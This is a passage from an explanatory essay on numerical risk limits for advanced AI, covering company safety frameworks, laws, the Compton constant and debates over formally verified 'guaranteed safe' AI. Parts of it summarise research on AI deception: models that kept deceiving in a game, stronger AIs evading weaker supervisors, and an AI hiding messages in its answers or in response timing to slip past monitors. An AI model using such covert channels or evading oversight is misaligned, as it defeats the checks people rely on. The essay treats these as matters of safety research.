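Giving every action an equal share is also wasteful, since an AI that corrects spelling doesn't need the same limit as one that designs proteins. If only 1 action in 10,000 could contribute to a catastrophe, 100,000 actions a year would share the allowance, and each could carry a risk of 10⁻¹¹. Someone would then have to show that the other actions carry no risk. By contrast, a guardrail that blocked only actions with a risk above 1 in 10,000, a stricter threshold than some in the exploding-bandit experiments, could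 allow an expected 100,000 catastrophes a year.

The allowance has to cover all AI systems combined. If ten companies each set their own limit at one in a million, the total risk could be ten times what the government meant to tolerate. If AI systems took a billion actions a day instead of a billion a year, the limit per action would fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The government would also have to define "catastrophe". A limit of one catastrophe in a million years is 200 times stricter than the British figure for a single industrial site if the word means 50 deaths, but about 800,000 times more lenient than the extended British line if it means everyone's death.

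### What have the AI companies promised?

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these by estimated risk, by model capabilities, or in other ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found that companies had defined them by capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says this is still the usual practice, with capabilities serving as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

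A capability threshold can be precise without specifying how much risk it permits. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with British government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses a threshold that Anthropic used for an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A model would cross it by succeeding in at least one attempt in ten on at least half of a set of tasks. Anthropic could measure that, but IAPS found it difficult to translate into risk to society. IAPS suggested limits such as "a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI". Such a limit also needs a period of time. If it applied to a year, it would be 100 times more lenient than a limit of one catastrophe in a million years.

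In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it did not attach a probability to "acceptable". It then dropped its promise to reach acceptable levels even if its competitors did not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, the company explains that the danger to society depends on every developer, and argues that the world could become less safe if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections.

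This is a good reason why no company can promise to keep total risk within a limit, but it is a weaker reason for a company not to state a limit on its own contribution, since that limit would remain meaningful whatever competitors did.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, for example that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy uses numbers to define capabilities. For example, one threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But the policy does not give an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and a separate trust must also approve the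 decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words. For example, it says that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", where misalignment means that the AI has goals its developer did not intend. It also says that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could agree with every sentence in the report and still differ by a factor of 100 on the chance that such misalignment exists and would go unmitigated. A reader who takes the two phrases to mean 5% and 60% will get 2%, while one who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80% will get 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

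The same problem affects comparisons over time. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell from the new rating that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold.

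OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for how low the risk must be. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also updated in 2025, likewise relies on capability levels and sets no maximum probability of harm. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical review of three companies' frameworks, objects that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules. It also criticises a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model first.

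### Laws that define the harm but not its probability

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a risk tolerance. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must sort each serious risk into tiers, justify how they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability, so two companies could follow it faithfully and accept very different risks.

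California's SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also chose 50 deaths but added a frequency of once in 5,000 years. California's legislature specified no frequency, and "material" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

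New York's legislature went further in the first version of its RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. That bill would have prohibited the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law by emphasizing published frameworks and incident reports. Neither version specifies an acceptable probability of critical harm.

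Britain has no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The report's summary does not propose a figure.

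| Document | Size of the harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear guidance | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| Anthropic's policy | Described in words | None |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
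| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Described in words | None |
| EU code of practice | Described in words | None |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |
| Summary of *Guardrails for growth* | Not defined | None |

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles on 30 November. A principle that humans must stay in control still leaves open how small the chance of losing control has to be.

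### Using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues think companies should define risk thresholds but not yet rely on them for most decisions. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for companies to persuade themselves that a finished product's risk is acceptable. A common limit also helps them spend money on the most serious dangers first, and leaves them free to replace a safety measure when they find a better one. But because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, the paper recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which companies can test for.

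For example, suppose AI may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe, and 20 groups a year try to cause one. Without AI, each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the total risk is about 1 in 50,000. Experts judge that an AI able to pass a certain laboratory test would raise each group's chance to 1 in 100,000. The total would then be about 1 in 5,000, an increase of 0.018 percentage points. That is over the limit, so passing the test becomes the capability threshold. A model that passes needs safeguards that prevent almost half of the increase.

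The inputs here are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but stating them lets critics see where they disagree, perhaps about the 20 groups or the effect of the AI. If a company announces only the laboratory test, critics can't tell how much risk it meant to permit.

The example measures marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers choose different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. The baseline can also move. If a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available, 20 releases that all follow the rule can raise the total risk to 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 times the original. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would avoid this by measuring the increase from a world without AI.

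### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI, proposed in May 2025 that companies calculate a single overall figure, the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. He named it the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped run the American atomic bomb project. Tegmark told the Guardian that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about their plans. He expected that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed, their agreement would create the political will for international safety rules.

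In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, later wrote that there had never been any such possibility. The best-known precedent for Tegmark's proposal may therefore be a number that did not describe the actual physical risk.

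Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build such AI at 90% or more. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, he and three students at MIT studied games in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, the supervisor succeeded in about 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the game. Estimating the probability of losing control from these rates takes a good deal of judgement. For example, an AI that could evade supervision might not try to, and developers might have other safeguards.

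The Compton constant is also only an estimate. A company could announce that it was 5% and carry on, so somebody would still have to set the limit. Tegmark would presumably answer that few governments would let a company carry on after it published such a figure.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. The word "constant" invites this objection, but a probability can describe one particular plan. If a company calculated a 4% risk for releasing a model now and 1% for releasing it after six more months of safety work, the two figures would show that waiting lowered the risk by three percentage points.

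### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for Members of Parliament, that experts still disagree about what risks AI poses and how likely they are. A figure such as 0.01% may therefore suggest knowledge that nobody has. People may also stop questioning its assumptions once it appears in a rule.

A company can publish a range for its risk estimate instead of a single number. If the range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in a million, the company has not shown that it meets the limit. It may need to wait, gather evidence or add safeguards. If the rule compared only the company's best guess with the limit, a guess of 1 in 2 million would be enough. Requiring the whole range to meet the limit is stricter, and the company doesn't have to claim more precision than the evidence supports.

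Calling a risk "low" does not remove the uncertainty in estimating it, and the claim is harder to prove wrong than a number. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators very rarely define risk thresholds in words alone. Still, numerical estimates are uncertain enough to rule out an automatic test in which a model passes at 0.9 in a million and fails at 1.1. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and would treat an estimate as one consideration among several.

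### Could companies game them?

A company that may release a model only if its estimated risk is below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. It could choose favourable assumptions, leave out a danger that is hard to model, or exploit the way the limit is defined. For example, a plan with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might pass a limit of 1 in 10,000 per action if the AI carried it out in 1,000 small steps. A limit on the total risk over a year would prevent this kind of splitting.

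Capability thresholds have the same weakness. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that one justification for abandoning the old version was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive comes from letting a company judge whether it must accept a large cost, so avoiding numbers for risk doesn't remove it.

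Outside review can help. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI that automates research, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found significant problems with the analysis and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The reviewers didn't need a numerical limit to make that judgment, but with one they could also have said whether the remaining doubt was large enough to matter.

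### Who should choose the limit?

The main objection to letting AI companies choose the limit is that most of the people who would bear the risk would not profit from it. This objection applies even if the companies' calculations are perfect. The companies also have no special authority on the questions involved in choosing a limit: how to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as new medicines, how much safety is worth paying for, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

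Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting risk thresholds. They suggest that companies experiment with thresholds in the meantime, because a company that releases a model is already accepting some level of risk, whether or not it states one. Public consultation can contribute too, as it did when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its safety goals. Anthropic also thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It warns that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

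A national government can speak only for its own citizens, however, and a large enough catastrophe would also harm people in other countries. The House of Commons committee points out that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could set a limit for models offered in Britain, but a model not offered there could still exceed it and harm people in Britain. The committee is therefore also gathering evidence on an international convention, which Britain could pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

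## Is a computable bound an advance or the same gap renamed?

A limit on risk is useful only if the estimate compared with it reflects real harm. Some critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it would. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, says that proving an AI safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers studied the threats directly, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

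Supporters reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least lets other people examine those beliefs. Both sides could be right, since a bound that only moves the problem can still make it easier to work on.

### Dickson's objection

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) starts with an example of what engineers can prove today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what a defective transistor might do to the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If those figures applied to Perseverance, eliminating software failures would have cut the chance of losing the mission from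 50% to about 40%.

With advanced AI, the rest of the risk involves living things and societies. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole body for years. It would also require knowing the body's starting state, and a map of just one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Some harms are hard even to define. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted out of context.

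Dickson also points out that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, yet nobody has produced one. He concludes that engineers will at best get short-term guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour.

Yudkowsky now accepts much of this. In "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that proving a superintelligent AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. Like the critics of verified software, they cite the attack that flips bits in memory chips.

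### Why the objection also applies to probabilities

Dickson argues mainly against the claim that engineers could prove a failure rate of zero. He would find it much more reasonable to use models for very rough estimates. But he thinks an estimate that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is far less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

One commenter objected that Dickson criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims and then treats the 2024 proposal as if it made the same ones. The objection is partly fair, because the 2024 definition accepts bounds above zero. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, makes a similar point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), where she calls the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy. For example, a verifier could prove that the probability of harm in the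 model is at most 1%, which is neither complete certainty of safety nor a mere estimate.

But accepting a 1% chance of harm instead of zero doesn't answer the objection. Suppose a screening model includes three ways a DNA sequence could hurt people, and a verifier proves that the total chance of harm is at most 1 in 10,000. If there is a fourth way, the bound leaves it out, just as a proof of zero would. Calculating a probability can even require more knowledge than proving that harm is impossible, because engineers usually need to know how likely events are as well as which ones are possible.

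In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) object to the 2024 definition because a policy can pass the verifier under a wrong model and still be catastrophic. They also studied how a wrong belief can survive contrary evidence. Language models from six families played a game in which honesty earned 10 points. Deception earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, so it was worth trying only if the chance of failure was below 45%. The researchers' instructions led some models to believe that this chance was at most 10%. Those models kept deceiving nearly every time, even when almost every attempt failed.

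The models got their beliefs from instructions, so the experiment reveals little about how an AI would form its own model of the world. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier's world model is also separate from the AI's beliefs, and people can replace it. But a verifier that only weighs a fixed list of theories can have the same problem. If every theory on the list puts the chance of failure at 10% or less, no amount of data will raise the estimate above 10%. The engineers therefore have to test the list as a whole. If each attempt had at most a 10% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row would be at most 1 in 1,000, so even a short run of failures would give the engineers good reason to discard the list.

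*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a different kind of limit, which more computing power would not remove. Any sound verification system will be unable to certify some cases because they contain more information than it can handle. This is a smaller problem in practice because engineers can choose designs they can verify, though they can't choose the world in the same way.

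### Models that err on the safe side

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. To support a guarantee, a model must include everything that can happen, but it may also include things that can't. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

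She applies the idea to Dickson's virus. Scientists could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. They could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and look for any pair that would let the virus in. If there were none, the virus could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is a mistake on the safe side.

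This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would do, although Ammann admits that the wider screening system she envisions is currently too hard to build. It is a weaker answer to the claim that nobody can list every harm in advance. One of Dickson's own examples is a sequence inserted directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. That sequence wouldn't need a viral protein to enter the cell, so it could pass the check and still do harm.

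Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general defence, arguing that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". The model can also include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.

They add that an AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so if AI can become that dangerous, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try.

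Ammann herself limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied under her post that he found such arguments frustrating, because advocates point to closed, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. He acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments.

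His complaint is reasonable, since a bound for a power grid's controller doesn't limit what a manipulative chatbot can do. Ammann answers that a verified grid would be harder for hostile people or AI systems to attack, so a narrow guarantee could still reduce the damage from an AI that has no guarantee.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Even a good model may stop matching the world, so the 2024 proposal includes monitors and backup controllers. Ammann describes one such design, called a black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to check a short time ahead.

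Suppose an advanced AI flies a drone, and a simple backup controller can bring the drone to a safe hover from any state in a certain region. At each step, the verifier predicts whether the drone will still be in that region two steps later. If it won't, the backup takes over at the next step. The engineers have to be right about how far the drone can move in two steps and what the backup can handle, including the strongest wind, but they don't have to prove that the AI flies well or model the whole flight.

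Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". If the guarantee depends on a model, though, monitoring is still useful because it checks whether the model still holds. His objection does apply to anyone who takes "guaranteed safe" to be a claim about the world. Another participant in the discussion, who works on the approach, sees it as providing several imperfect layers of protection and suggested that "guaranteed" is therefore a misnomer.

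A monitor may also check the wrong thing. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works on AI systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions, and warns that accurate predictions do not show that a system is safe. Mistakes can enter at six stages, including when the system observes its surroundings, compares plans, acts, and learns from the results. If an AI correctly predicts that a shortcut will injure someone but gives the injury too little weight, a monitor that checks only its predictions will find nothing wrong.

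### Letting outsiders check the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues write that in other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state every assumption behind its risk calculation, and the regulator can challenge them. They want the same for AI. If a developer states that its model of a drone allows for winds of up to 50 kilometres an hour, the regulator can look up how often the wind is stronger. An assurance that the drone is "safe in normal weather" gives the regulator much less to check.

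Dickson objects that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the buyer has that same machine. The wiring may be different, or somebody may have added a backdoor. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Outsiders would therefore need access to the machine as well as the calculation.

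### Omohundro on capable adversaries

Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers that Dickson criticises, doesn't think the difficulty of proof is an excuse for doing without it. Replying to Hatfield-Dodds under Ammann's post, he wrote that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses.

This is a strong argument against relying on failure rates from tests, since an attacker who finds the one bad input in a billion can use it every time.

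Omohundro replied to Dickson that models of physical things can support more than rough approximations over short periods. Engineers, for example, have precise rules for designing bridges, and many bridges have stood for centuries. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the rules. Another participant objected that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover everything a specified class of adversary could do.

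He gives good reasons for wanting such proofs, but they don't make the proofs easier to obtain. An adversary that can find every flaw in a system can also look for flaws in the model behind the proof. His argument works best when engineers can limit what the adversary can do, for example by allowing it to reach a machine only through a few digital channels.

His own proposal for DNA synthesisers is of this kind. A body such as a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a proof would ensure that the synthesiser made nothing else. That could stop a hostile AI from ordering a known pathogen. The safety of the listed sequences would still depend on the board's judgement. He says he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe.

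### Four questions about a guarantee

These arguments affect some kinds of guarantee more than others. The table compares four kinds that engineers might offer for the robot arm.

| Guarantee | Does doubt about the model change the number? | Could observation show it to be wrong about the real arm? | Would a different number change a decision? | What stays outside the number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
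| Absolute proof | No | Yes, one escape is enough | There is no other number, only "proved" or "not proved" | Any false assumption |
| Bayesian bound | Yes, if the doubt is between listed theories | Yes, but it usually takes several escapes | Yes | Theories not on the list |
| Worst-case bound over a credal set | Yes, if the doubt widens the set upwards | Yes, but it usually takes several escapes | Yes, unless the bound is close to 100% | Probabilities outside the set |
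| Test-based estimate | No, it uses no world model | Yes, but it usually takes several escapes | Yes | Conditions that nobody tested |

The first column contains the clearest advance. An engineer who more strongly suspects that the gears are worn will calculate a higher risk from the same clean runs, while the risk in a proof stays at zero. The engineer can include this suspicion in the calculation only because worn gears are on the list. A general worry that everyone has overlooked something changes none of the four numbers and must be counted separately as argument doubt.

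An absolute proof is the easiest to refute, because a single escape shows that one of its assumptions is false. One escape doesn't refute a bound of 1 in 10,000 per run. Two escapes in 1,000 runs would be strong evidence against it, since the chance of two or more would be only about 1 in 200 if the true risk were 1 in 10,000. For a catastrophe that ends civilisation, this kind of evidence would come too late.

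An explicit model can help because it also predicts ordinary events, which engineers can check before anything goes badly wrong. The surgical robot's first model assumed that the controller reacted instantly, and timing it was enough to show that it didn't. That model supported an absolute proof, so the advantage comes from the explicit model, not from a probability.

Numbers matter most for the third question. The calculation can show where most of the risk comes from, so that the engineers know whether to replace the gears or the brake first. They can also compare the bound with a limit, if somebody has set one, but this isn't yet possible for AI catastrophes because the main AI companies have set no limit. A bound would also be of little use if the danger is as large as *If Anyone Builds It* claims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a car speeding towards a cliff, and the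 people in that car don't need a more precise estimate of the risk to know they should stop.

All four guarantees leave something out. Ammann discusses an AI that might hide messages in its answers to influence people. She proposes proving that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information (a single yes or no). A reader of her post pointed out that the AI might also send a signal by answering some questions faster than others. Even a correct proof would not cover this timing.

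*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that Bengio and colleagues' 2024 bound assumes much of what it should establish, but still treats the theorem as real progress. The theorem gives mathematicians definite problems to work on, such as what happens to the bound when the true theory is missing. Hatfield-Dodds's question of whether a model matches the world well enough is harder to work on in that form. The gap remains, but researchers can now describe parts of it precisely.

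### Can a number invite too much trust?

According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, quantitative bounds could give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The comparison could mislead people. Regulators based aviation's limit of one in a billion partly on accident records, but an AI company might one day announce the same figure based only on a model, and many readers would not notice the difference.

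Other industries have had this problem. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure was based more on confidence than on calculation. But because they gave a number instead of saying "very unlikely", the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, could show how implausible their estimate was. It implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

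A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did use an explicit model. Its summary estimated the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year for 100 plants, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Reviewers later found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed to the accident, and the study had identified both as important sources of risk.

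Neither case shows that an informal argument would have been safer. NASA's managers might have been just as confident without a figure, and a qualitative study might not have drawn attention to small leaks. The nuclear case suggests that a model can be useful even when its headline number is unreliable, if engineers read the rest of the analysis. A company that published only the bound would lose that benefit, and people might still trust the number too much.
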